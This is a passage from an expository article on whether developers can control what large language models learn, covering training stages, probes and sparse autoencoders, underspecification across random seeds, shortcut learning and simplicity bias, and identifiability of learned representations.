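# Controlling What Models Learn from Large, Varied Training Data

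## What would it mean to control what a model learns?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which nobody sets by hand. Instead, developers gather an enormous body of text and have the program predict it piece by piece, while an automatic procedure corrects the weights. The text is usually a heterogeneous corpus, a training set that combines many sources, topics and styles, mostly without reliable labels to identify them. It may include encyclopedia articles, websites, academic papers and computer code. A model learns facts, grammar, some translation skill and habits of tone from this mixture, along with many associations that its developers never listed.

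Controlling what a model learns would mean deciding, or at least predicting, which of these things it acquires and in what form. Some of the unlisted associations do harm. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, cite earlier findings that some language models use gender stereotypes about first names when they make hiring decisions, a behavior no developer set out to teach.

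### How developers train a model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for instance, splits "metaphysics" into three tokens. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how these models are trained. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. Given "The cat is on the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the corpus.

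The measure of error, which Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, write out in full, is

error = −log P(next token | preceding tokens),

added up over the whole corpus. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half incurs an error of about 0.69 at that point; one that gave it a probability of one in a hundred incurs about 4.6. The procedure works out, for every weight, which small change would reduce the error, makes that change, and moves on to the next batch of text. Nothing in the formula mentions truth, grammar or doctors. A model acquires such things because they helped to lower the error, or because they came along with something that did.

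Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses the broad corpus. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a recent case in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*, since they released the data, the code and the intermediate versions of their models. Their pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom the models to long documents. Fine-tuning, which the Olmo team calls post-training, came last. It used worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the data for this last stage at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining text.

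The middle stage, midtraining, is the least clearly defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, typically one with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than fine-tuning. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe its purpose as improving chosen abilities while preserving general ones. Millière and Buckner point out that learning to predict the next token gives a model no preference for truthful, useful or inoffensive language, so developers use fine-tuning to add one.

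### Representations, and two tools for reading them

Each layer of a model turns every token of the text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. This vector is the model's representation of the input at that point. Single entries rarely correspond to anything a person could name, so researchers look for patterns across many entries.

One tool for this is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the vectors. They might collect the vectors for a few thousand biographies, mark which ones describe doctors, and fit a weighted sum of the entries that separates the two groups. If the sum also works on new biographies, the vectors contain the information in a simple form. Information can also be present without being in a simple form. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the eye. The signal leaving the retina contains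 the identity of the object in view, but it needs much further processing before a simple decoder could pick that identity out.

An and colleagues used a method closely related to the probe. They took nine pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he", computed the difference between the vectors in each pair, and extracted the main axis of difference. Any other vector's position along this axis is its gender score. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier using only this score correctly guessed the gender associated with a first name 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent using the full vector. In Mistral-7B, the score alone did noticeably worse.

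A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each representation x as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b.

Each v is a fixed direction, each f measures how strongly that feature is active on the current input, and b is a constant. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave their dictionaries 64 times as many features as the vector has entries. They penalised the network for inaccurate reconstruction and for large coefficients, so that most of the f's are zero on any given input. A person then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and names it, guessing at what it represents. The reconstruction also left out between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation in the vectors, and both tools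 have more fundamental limits.

### What kind of knowledge, and what it stands for

There are two things a developer might want to control. One is the type of knowledge a model acquires.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact | Lima is the capital of Peru |
| Skill | translating English into French |
| Rule | an English verb agrees with its subject |
| Concept | doctor |
| Disposition | a tendency to turn down certain requests |

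Behaviour alone often doesn't show which type of thing a model has learned. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", not "do". A model could get this right by following the rule of agreement or by having stored many similar phrases. Marks and colleagues looked inside a very small model, Pythia-70M, and found something close to the rule. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others detect that an inserted clause has begun, which helps the model keep track of the subject's number until the clause ends. But the mechanism for simple sentences overlapped with this one less than one might expect, so the single rule in a grammar book was at least partly several rules inside the model.

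The other thing to control is meaning, or what an internal state stands for. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active on "cardiologist", "ward round" and "prescribed", and labels it "doctor", but the feature is also somewhat active on "he" and inactive on "she". Someone who asks what this feature means could be asking any of three different questions.

They may want to know what the feature correlates with. Baker and colleagues describe this as the least restrictive notion of representation, under which any state that carries information about something represents it, as a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. The feature then represents both doctors and men, with no reason to favour one over the other. It also cannot be wrong, because firing on the biography of a male accountant would just be part of the correlation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation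 Genesis* (2026) holds that carrying information, as tree rings do about a tree's age, is not enough for representation, and that a state represents something only if the system's further operations depend on what the state is about.

The second reading is what the model uses the feature for. To find out, researchers set the feature to zero and see how the output changes. If the medical vocabulary stays the same but the next pronoun changes from "he" to "she", the model was using its "doctor" feature as a sign of gender. Philosophers disagree on how to state the criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's version, which requires that a system use the information to perform a particular task, and objects that tying representation to tasks sacrifices too much generality. The tie is still useful to a developer, because a feature that is harmless in summarising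 case notes may decide the outcome in sorting job applications, and testing the first task reveals little about the second. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that the state must be capable of misrepresenting, a condition that correlation could not support. Once the "doctor" feature has a function, firing on the accountant counts as an error, and that error can explain a wrong answer.

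On the last reading, the question is whether the feature matches the human concept. A doctor is a person of any gender who is qualified to practise medicine, so the feature matches only if it depends on that qualification and nothing else. A feature could fail to match even if it correlated strongly with being a doctor and the model used it heavily.

Real cases fail at each of these points. *FIND* (2020) gives an early example, a classifier trained to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses'. Some of its features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", combining gender and occupation in one unit, so switching off such a feature removes both.

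An and colleagues found that a model's internal score for how feminine a name is does not always match the bias in its answers. They put 470 first names into the same biographies, with pronouns removed, and asked four models for the person's occupation. A more feminine score generally went with a higher probability for female-dominated jobs. For "physician", however, the score suggested a bias that did not show in how often the model answered correctly, and for "nurse" the answers showed a bias that the score did not suggest. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a larger mismatch in models that take images as well as text. When the models were shown people at work with their faces hidden and had to choose a gender, they answered "male" for florists as well as for construction workers. For some occupations, the internal state midway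 through the network leaned female while the answer was still male, so a prediction based only on that state would have been wrong.

Marks and colleagues give the clearest example of the gap between use and the human concept. They trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested it on a balanced set that also contained female professors and male nurses. It named the profession correctly in 61.9 per cent of cases, but its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4 per cent, so the output called "professor" mostly meant "man". They used a sparse autoencoder to find 67 features behind the classifier's decisions, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and removed those. After some retraining, accuracy on profession rose to 93.1 per cent and the match with gender fell to 52.0 per cent, close to chance.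 *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) has since repeated the experiment with a method that needs fewer features and much less computing time, although people still pick out the gender-related features by hand.

Some critics argue that models cannot learn meaning from text alone. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and argue that a system which sees only the expressions cannot learn that relation. Their example is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people, learns to imitate one of them, and cannot help when the other asks how to fight off a bear with sticks. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, reply that "understanding" covers several abilities, that knowing how words relate to each other is one of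 them, and that an octopus with twenty years of internet traffic to learn from might give a sensible answer about the bear. Bender and Koller's argument is weaker against models that also learn from images or human ratings. It also doesn't affect the three readings above, since researchers can test each of them whether or not the model understands anything.

### Three demands

Control over what a model learns concerns its weights. The developer must specify the content beforehand, training must produce that content on every run, and somebody must be able to verify afterwards that it is there. Soatto and colleagues use "controllability" differently, to mean the power to steer a finished model into a given state by choosing the prompt.

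A programmer who builds a staff register for a hospital meets all three. She creates one column for occupation and another for gender, and lists the values each may take. If she runs the same script again, she gets the same table. She can check that an entry says "surgeon" by reading the row, and changing the gender column does not change the occupation column. The register itself understands nothing. Programmers of classical language systems could likewise be sure what their symbols meant because, as Millière and Buckner note, they supplied the interpretation from outside.

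A trained model may meet none of these three requirements. The developer specifies an error measure and a set of documents, neither of which lists what the model should learn. Midtraining narrows the target somewhat, but "better at mathematics" is still much less specific than a database's column definition. Reliability is also a problem because one training procedure can produce models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, which is called underspecification. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining of their larger model twice in parallel, merged the results, and used evaluations to decide which version to keep. This is sensible engineering, but it selects for scores. Anyone can download the training text of their model, Olmo 3, but the model still has no equivalent of a database row where one could read what it learned.

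Verification is hard even in small cases. Marks and colleagues repaired the professor and nurse classifier without gender labels, using only a person's judgement about each of 67 features. But they needed the labels to show that the repair had worked, because they had to build a test set in which gender and profession were uncorrelated. They could build it because they knew which second property to worry about. Nobody has a list of such properties for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

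## Why does good performance not settle what was learned?

Developers judge a model largely by its score on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is set aside for testing. A high score means the model has found a rule that works on data of that kind, but several very different rules may work equally well.

Suppose a developer wants a program that tells cows from camels, and collects 500 photographs of each. Every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A model could learn the shapes of the two animals, or only that green ground means "cow" and yellow ground means "camel". Both rules label all 1,000 images correctly. Both also work on held-out images, which have the same backgrounds because they come from the same collection.

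To tell the rules apart, the developer needs a different test, such as one that swaps the backgrounds in half of the pictures. The shape rule still scores 100 per cent, but the background rule gets every altered picture wrong, so its score falls to 50 per cent. The background was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what people meant the model to learn.

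### One procedure, many possible models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the general form of this problem, called underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. When several models score equally high, arbitrary details of the training run decide which one the developer gets, except under special conditions that theorists have worked out.

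Their simplest example contains no neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infections at first grows at the rate

growth = β − 1/D,

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference between the two terms. With β = 0.3 and D = 10 the growth rate is 0.2 a day, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 0.2, so both versions fit the early data. But the first predicts a peak at which about 30 per cent of the population is infected at once, and the second a peak below 5 per cent.

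Nobody can write down the alternatives for a large network in this way, so D'Amour and colleagues produced them by training the same model on the same data many times. They changed only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights, and checked that the copies had matching held-out scores. Then they ran stress tests, which are test sets designed to expose reliance on a particular feature, like the photographs with swapped backgrounds. If the copies differed much more on a stress test than on the ordinary test, the training procedure had not determined that aspect of their behaviour.

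In vision, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on held-out images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average dropped to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. A larger model, pretrained on 300 million images and fine-tuned 30 times, did far better on damaged images, but the standard deviation across its copies still rose from 0.1 points on normal images to 1.9 on images with very low contrast.

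The medical case was a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies, which differed only in the random start of fine-tuning, performed similarly on the standard test. They varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. There were only 287 of these photographs, but the calculated probability of so large a difference arising by chance alone was less than one in a hundred. A clinic with a new camera would therefore have got a better or worse system by luck. The evidence from a similar model for skin conditions was weaker because sampling noise could explain most of the variation between its copies.

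D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, five times, and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. They also measured how closely each model's treatment of occupations followed the actual share of women in those jobs in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Accuracy was almost unrelated to this correlation, so a developer who chose the most accurate model would have had little control over how strongly it stereotyped occupations by gender. Models from the same pretraining run also tended to resemble each other, so part of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

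Comparing models trained with different random seeds doesn't reveal every shortcut, because some shortcuts predict the answer better than the intended feature does. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had already judged to be cancerous. The marks may have carried information that the rest of the photograph lacked, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower. Training on such photographs favors using the ink whatever the seed, so fifty copies could agree and all be wrong in a clinic where lesions aren't marked.

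### Larger models since 2020

Work from 2025 and 2026 finds that the average performance of larger language models is fairly repeatable, but some of their more specific behaviour still depends on the random seed. The evidence is limited because repeating pretraining is expensive. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of models, giving ten runs at each of five sizes, but the largest model has only 410 million weights.

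Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of these runs at each size. For a given stretch of text, they took the probabilities p and q that two runs assign to each possible next token, and computed

difference = Σ p · log(p/q),

which is zero when the two runs agree completely. At first the runs became more alike, since they were all learning how common each word is. Between roughly step 256 and step 2,000 they moved sharply apart as they began to use context, although the error of each run kept falling. They were all getting better at prediction, in different ways. Later the larger models slowly came back together, but the smallest never did. Agreement was best on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens the runs ended up further apart than they had been before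 any training, and names and specialist terms, which carry much of a model's factual knowledge, are mostly rare.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from training first on artificial strings of brackets, using models of up to 3 billion weights and three seeds. Without the bracket training, the three runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a range of tasks, and adding it raised each average by 1.7 to 1.9 points. On a test of English grammar, however, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. A researcher with only one run might have reported either that the method harms grammar or that it helps.

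Fine-tuning seeds seem to matter less in large models than D'Amour and colleagues' results might suggest. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each, and then swapped the two fine-tuning datasets. The seed made a small difference, and models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. But they did not pretrain either model a second time, so they could not test whether another pretraining run on the same corpus would have produced the same biases, and the BERT results are a reason to doubt that it would.

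### What breaks the tie

Nothing in the 1,000 photographs favours shape over ground, so what the model learns depends on the learner's inductive bias. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines this as the set of assumptions a learning algorithm uses to generalise from a limited number of examples. Researchers can probe it by training a model on a few examples and observing how it extrapolates.

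A model always has some such bias, which a developer can change but not remove. Suppose the trained model has to give each of three new photographs one of two labels. There are eight possible sets of correct labels, and whatever the model answers, it will get an average of 1.5 out of three right across the eight. For any number of photographs, the average is half right. The no-free-lunch theorem rests on this idea and says that no learner does better than guessing when averaged over every conceivable pattern in the unseen data. A learner that does better in practice must favour some patterns over others, and the ones it favours must happen to be common in the world.

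Neural networks tend to favour simple functions, which is known as simplicity bias. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that a network's design can explain this bias even before any training, and that much of it comes from the ReLU, a common component that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. It also finds tasks on which a network with a different bias does better. In the cow example, simplicity favours the wrong rule, because a few green pixels are enough to identify grass, while a cow's outline changes with its posture and the camera angle.

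*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that a network's preference for simple models is a substantive assumption that needs its own justification, even though simplicity is often treated as a mark of truth. One possible defence is that the laws of nature tend to be simple, but that does little to rule out shortcuts, since "green means cow" is simple too. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe something. "Cow" is one short word in English, but it may be a far more complicated idea than "green" for a network that starts from pixels.

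Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this preference into a calculation. They model the learner as choosing the rule with the lowest total cost,

cost = bits to describe the rule + N × bits per label,

where N is the number of training examples and the last term is the rule's average prediction error, measured with logarithms to base 2. To estimate the first term, they look at how much error a network accumulates while it is still learning the rule, so a simple rule is one that a network picks up quickly.

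With the original photographs, both rules predict every label perfectly, so the second term is zero. The learner picks the rule with the shorter description, and another million pictures of cows on grass would not change that. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 training images are exceptions, showing cows on sand or camels on grass. The background rule still scores 99 per cent. If the model gives 99 per cent probability to the label the background suggests, its error is about 0.08 bits per image, or 81 bits over the whole set. The learner then changes to the shape rule only if that rule takes fewer than 81 extra bits to describe, which is very few for the outline of a cow. Fifty exceptions would raise the total error to about 286 bits. Keeping the rate at one per cent but collecting 100,000 images would raise it to about 8,100. A large network could also keep the background rule and memorise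 the ten exceptions, which would bring its training score to 100 per cent.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The networks had to classify each digit as smaller or greater than five, and its colour was an easy but unreliable clue. The researchers calculated how much data networks should need before relying on shape more than colour, then trained networks to check the prediction. In a second version, small watermarks predicted the answer better than the digit did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. The networks relied on the digit with a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks with more. Across both versions, the predicted and actual turning points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks changed gradually. More data thus removed a simple shortcut but later introduced a complicated one. The task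 is small and artificial, and real features overlap in ways that the theory does not yet cover.

### Do broad data remove shortcuts?

Modern models are trained on far more varied data than 1,000 photographs from two places. A corpus gathered from the web includes cows on beaches, in barns and on milk cartons, and each of these counts against the background rule. This is a good reason to expect models trained on varied data to rely less on accidental links like the one between cows and grass, and there is evidence that they do.

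*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text. One test asks whether a car is a city car or a country car. The pictures are composites, and the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may point to the wrong answer. The paper scored each model on the combination where it did worst. These scores rose with the amount of training data (correlation 0.41) but were almost unrelated to model size (0.05).

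The benefit of more data did not continue indefinitely. Models trained on unfiltered web collections of increasing size had these average scores on the hardest combination:

| Image-text pairs in the collection | Score |
|---|---|
| 13 million | 21% |
| 128 million | 41% |
| 1 billion | 62% |
| 12.8 billion | 61% |

Choosing the data carefully seemed to help further. Models trained on a curated set of about 2 billion pairs averaged 79 per cent, while those trained on a slightly larger unfiltered set averaged 54 per cent. These averages mix models of different designs, so Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole difference to curation. But models trained on curated data also did better in comparisons that held the design fixed.

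Ordinary test scores hid much of this variation. Two of the models scored 83.1 and 83.0 per cent on ImageNet, but 86.4 and 31.2 per cent on the hardest combination of car and surroundings. With only two possible answers, guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the second model's 31.2 per cent suggests that it relied more on the surroundings than on the car.

Varied training data helps a model avoid a misleading correlation only if the data contains exceptions to it, and some correlations have almost none. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP, a widely used model trained on varied data, resists misleading cues better than simpler classifiers do. But *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) finds that railway tracks still lead CLIP to answer "train" when the picture shows something else. Errors on unusual backgrounds can have causes other than shortcuts. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*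 (2025) found that, for some versions of CLIP, the loss of accuracy remained after the background was removed.

Counting gives a clearer case. Nearly every dog in photographs has four legs, so a model that recognises a dog and recalls the number four will be right about as often as one that counts. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair shows a normal subject, and the other has been edited to change the number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. People answered correctly 98.9 per cent of the time on the normal images and 97.5 per cent on the edited ones, while sixteen recent vision-language models averaged 91.6 and 49.5 per cent. Of the models' errors, 77 per cent gave the usual number for that subject, whereas poor counting alone would have spread the errors over many numbers. Models were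 especially likely to miss a part that had been removed.

Better models did not reliably avoid this. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal images, 96.9 per cent, but scored 47.5 per cent on the edited ones, where the best score by any model was 64.6 per cent. Telling the models that some pictures had been altered raised their average only to 53.8 per cent, and letting four of them reason before answering added about four points. In an earlier test, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models averaged 2.12 per cent accuracy when counting the legs of animals that had been given an extra one. The two tests used different images and models, so the difference between their results does not measure progress.

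Language models can also acquire new shortcuts after very broad pretraining. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) took OLMo-2 models that had already learned from about 3 trillion tokens and fine-tuned them on facts about people, places and organisations. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, scored 0.94 when the pattern matched the type of fact, but only 0.40 when the same facts appeared in another type's pattern. The smallest model, with 1 billion weights, did about as badly. Replacing key words with their opposites made little difference when the pattern matched.

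Shaib and colleagues planted that correlation themselves, so the experiment shows that models will learn such a shortcut, but it doesn't show how often ordinary data contain one. Their tests on existing datasets gave mixed results. When the prompt used another task's pattern, OLMo-2-7B's score on judging a message's mood fell from 0.85 to 0.48, while Llama-4-Maverick's score on a test of logical inference fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

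Developers can add the missing exceptions to the training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns that affect vision-language models and fine-tuned models on artificial examples that break some of them. The models also improved on patterns that were not in the fine-tuning data, so they had learned something more general than corrections for specific patterns. But their overall performance fell, perhaps because relying on such patterns usually gives the right answer on ordinary pictures.

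## Do separately trained models learn the same representations, and are they the right ones?

Test scores measure a model's outputs, but a developer who wants to control what a model learns also needs to know whether a second training run would produce the same representations, and whether those representations correspond to anything in the world. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives these two properties separate names because most earlier work treated them as one.

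Suppose a computer draws pictures of a white square on a black background, varying only the square's horizontal position and size. A network learns to compress each picture into two numbers from which it can redraw the picture. Statistical identifiability means that every training run produces the same two numbers for each picture, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the two numbers are the square's position and size, again up to a simple transformation.

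Write f(x) for one run's representation of picture x, f'(x) for another run's, and u(x) for the true position and size. Let h be the simple transformation and ε the error that one is willing to accept. For runs that reach the lowest possible training error, the definitions require

statistical: distance between f(x) and h(f'(x)) ≤ ε

structural: distance between h(f(x)) and u(x) ≤ ε.

If every run recovers position and size, the runs agree with each other. But agreement doesn't show that they recovered position and size, since every run could learn the same shortcut, such as recognizing cows by the grass behind them.

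Whether a network passes depends on which transformations count as simple. A network whose two numbers each mix position and size passes if h can be any rotation, but fails if h can only reorder the numbers and flip their signs. Reading size from a single number requires the stricter version.

### What equal predictions guarantee

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved the best-known result about statistical identifiability, for a family of models that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT. The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

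A language model of this kind turns the text so far, x, into a final vector f(x). It also stores a vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the product f(x)·g(y). The scores become probabilities through

log p(y | x) = f(x)·g(y) − c(x),

where c(x) is a normaliser, the same for every token, that makes the probabilities add up to one.

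Now take a second model, with vectors f' and g', that gives exactly the same probabilities to every token after every text. Then

f(x)·g(y) − c(x) = f'(x)·g'(y) − c'(x).

The same equation holds for a reference token y₀, say "the". Subtracting it removes both normalisers:

f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = f'(x)·[g'(y) − g'(y₀)].

If the vectors have M entries, choose M different tokens y and write down this equation for each. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the M differences g(y) − g(y₀), and L' the matching matrix for the second model. The M equations become

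Lᵀ f(x) = L'ᵀ f'(x),

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. If L has an inverse, it follows that

f(x) = A f'(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L'ᵀ.

The matrix A does not depend on x, so the same linear transformation turns the second model's representation of any text into the first model's.

The requirement that L have an inverse is called the diversity condition. The M differences must be linearly independent, so the model needs at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily have enough outputs. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer entries in its vectors. A classifier with ten categories and 500 entries in its vectors has too few outputs to meet the condition.

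A small example shows what the theorem leaves open. Let f(x) = (1, 2) and g(y) = (3, 1). Their product is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. A quarter-turn of both vectors gives f'(x) = (−2, 1) and g'(y) = (−1, 3), whose product is also 2 + 3 = 5. Applying the same quarter-turn to every text and token vector therefore produces a second model with identical predictions, but the first entry of the text's representation changes from 1 to −2. A researcher who had labelled the first entry "doctor" in the original model could not use that label in the second.

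A linear probe, however, can be converted to work on the other model. If it computes a property from the first model as a weighted sum w·f(x), the weights Aᵀw give exactly the same property from the second.

Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still differ in which texts they place close together. If we multiply the first entry of every f(x) by ten and divide the first entry of every g(y) by ten, all predictions stay the same, but the distances between representations can change. Suppose three texts are at (1, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 4), so the nearest neighbour of the first is the second. After the rescaling they are at (10, 2), (20, 2) and (10, 4), and the nearest neighbour of the first is the third.

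The theorem applies to perfect training on unlimited data. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to matching up to a linear transformation with more data, larger networks and longer training. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained Pythia models with 160 million weights each. After the best linear transformation, the average mismatch was 13 per cent of the diameter of the representation space, compared with 22 per cent when they only reordered the entries. They call the alignment of such models excellent, but a pair of image models in the same comparison matched to within 4 per cent.

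### When predictions are only nearly equal

In practice, two training runs give at best nearly equal predictions, and these do not guarantee nearly equal representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They measure how close the predictions are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Fehlauer and colleagues also used to compare language models with different seeds. The KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation brings their representations close together.

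In a two-dimensional version of Nielsen and colleagues' construction, one model has the vectors for "cat", "dog", "ship" and "truck" around a circle in that order, and the vector for each photograph points most nearly towards its correct label. A second model uses the order "cat", "ship", "dog", "truck". Both models give the correct label the highest probability, but they rank the other labels differently because "cat" is next to "dog" in the first model and next to "ship" in the second. Lengthening all the label vectors gives the correct label almost all of the probability, so the disagreement over the other labels shrinks towards zero, but the photograph vectors stay the same. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence between the models' predictions dropped from 0.89 to 0.0001. The linear similarity of the representations, which would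 be 1 for a perfect match, never rose above 0.001.

They found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two runs had almost the same test error (1.19 and 1.18), but their linear similarity was only 0.55, so models with nearly equal scores can still learn different representations. This pair is weak evidence about models with nearly equal predictions, because the KL divergence between the two was large, about 1.1. The networks were also limited to two numbers per picture, far fewer than a normal model has. In separate tests on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

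Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, look for a measure of closeness that does give a guarantee. The KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so it barely registers whether a model gives an unlikely token one chance in a million or one in a billion. The logarithms of those probabilities, however, differ by 6.9. The new measure compares the scores themselves, known as logits:

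(logit distance)² = average over inputs x of Σ [score(x, y) − score'(x, y)]²,

where the sum runs over all labels y and each model's scores are first shifted to average zero. A small logit distance does force the two representations to be nearly linear transformations of each other.

A small KL divergence helps only if no probability is ever very small. If τ is the lowest probability that either model gives to any label, then

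(logit distance)² ≤ [4 (log τ)² / τ] × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor in brackets at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 then guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 23,000, which is too loose to be useful. The ordinary training error is closely related to the KL divergence, so a low error gives only a similarly weak guarantee.

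This matters when developers use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's output. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on pictures of birds from 33 classes, each labelled with an attribute such as crest colour. They then trained students on the teachers' outputs for the classes and tested whether a linear classifier could still predict the attribute from the students' representations.

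| Model | Correct class | Correct attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student that minimised KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student that matched logits | 92% | 75% |

The KL student classified slightly more accurately than its teacher, but a linear probe could recover almost no information about the attribute from it. Guessing the attribute would be right about 3 per cent of the time. A developer who has checked that a teacher has a concept therefore cannot assume that the student has it too. Matching logits also has a drawback, because a teacher's scores for very unlikely labels may be mostly noise. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models, where distillation is common.

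### Layers before the last

The linear theorem covers only the final vector before the prediction, while much of what interests researchers happens in earlier layers. The main theorem of Nelson and colleagues extends to these. Split the network at any layer into an encoder, which produces the internal representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into the output. Assume that all of the best training runs compute the same outputs, and that no decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. The internal representations of any two runs then match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

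ε = C × √(2L + L²),

where C does not depend on the model.

When L is zero, both decoders preserve distances exactly. If they also produce the same outputs, the distances between inputs must be the same in both internal representations. The representations can then differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift of the whole set of points. The bound loosens quickly as distortion grows, with the square root reaching 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1.

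Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks that compress and redraw handwritten digits, designed so that the researchers could limit the distortion. Separate runs agreed more closely when distortion was lower, as the theorem predicts. The condition is hard to check in large networks, but several popular training techniques push networks towards low distortion, which may help explain why separate runs are often so similar.

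### Recovering the factors behind the data

For structural identifiability, separate runs must agree, and the representation they learn must also match the factors that produced the data. A representation is called disentangled if each of its entries varies with only one of these factors. By 2018, researchers had proposed several methods for learning disentangled representations from unlabelled images. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no such method can work for every kind of data.

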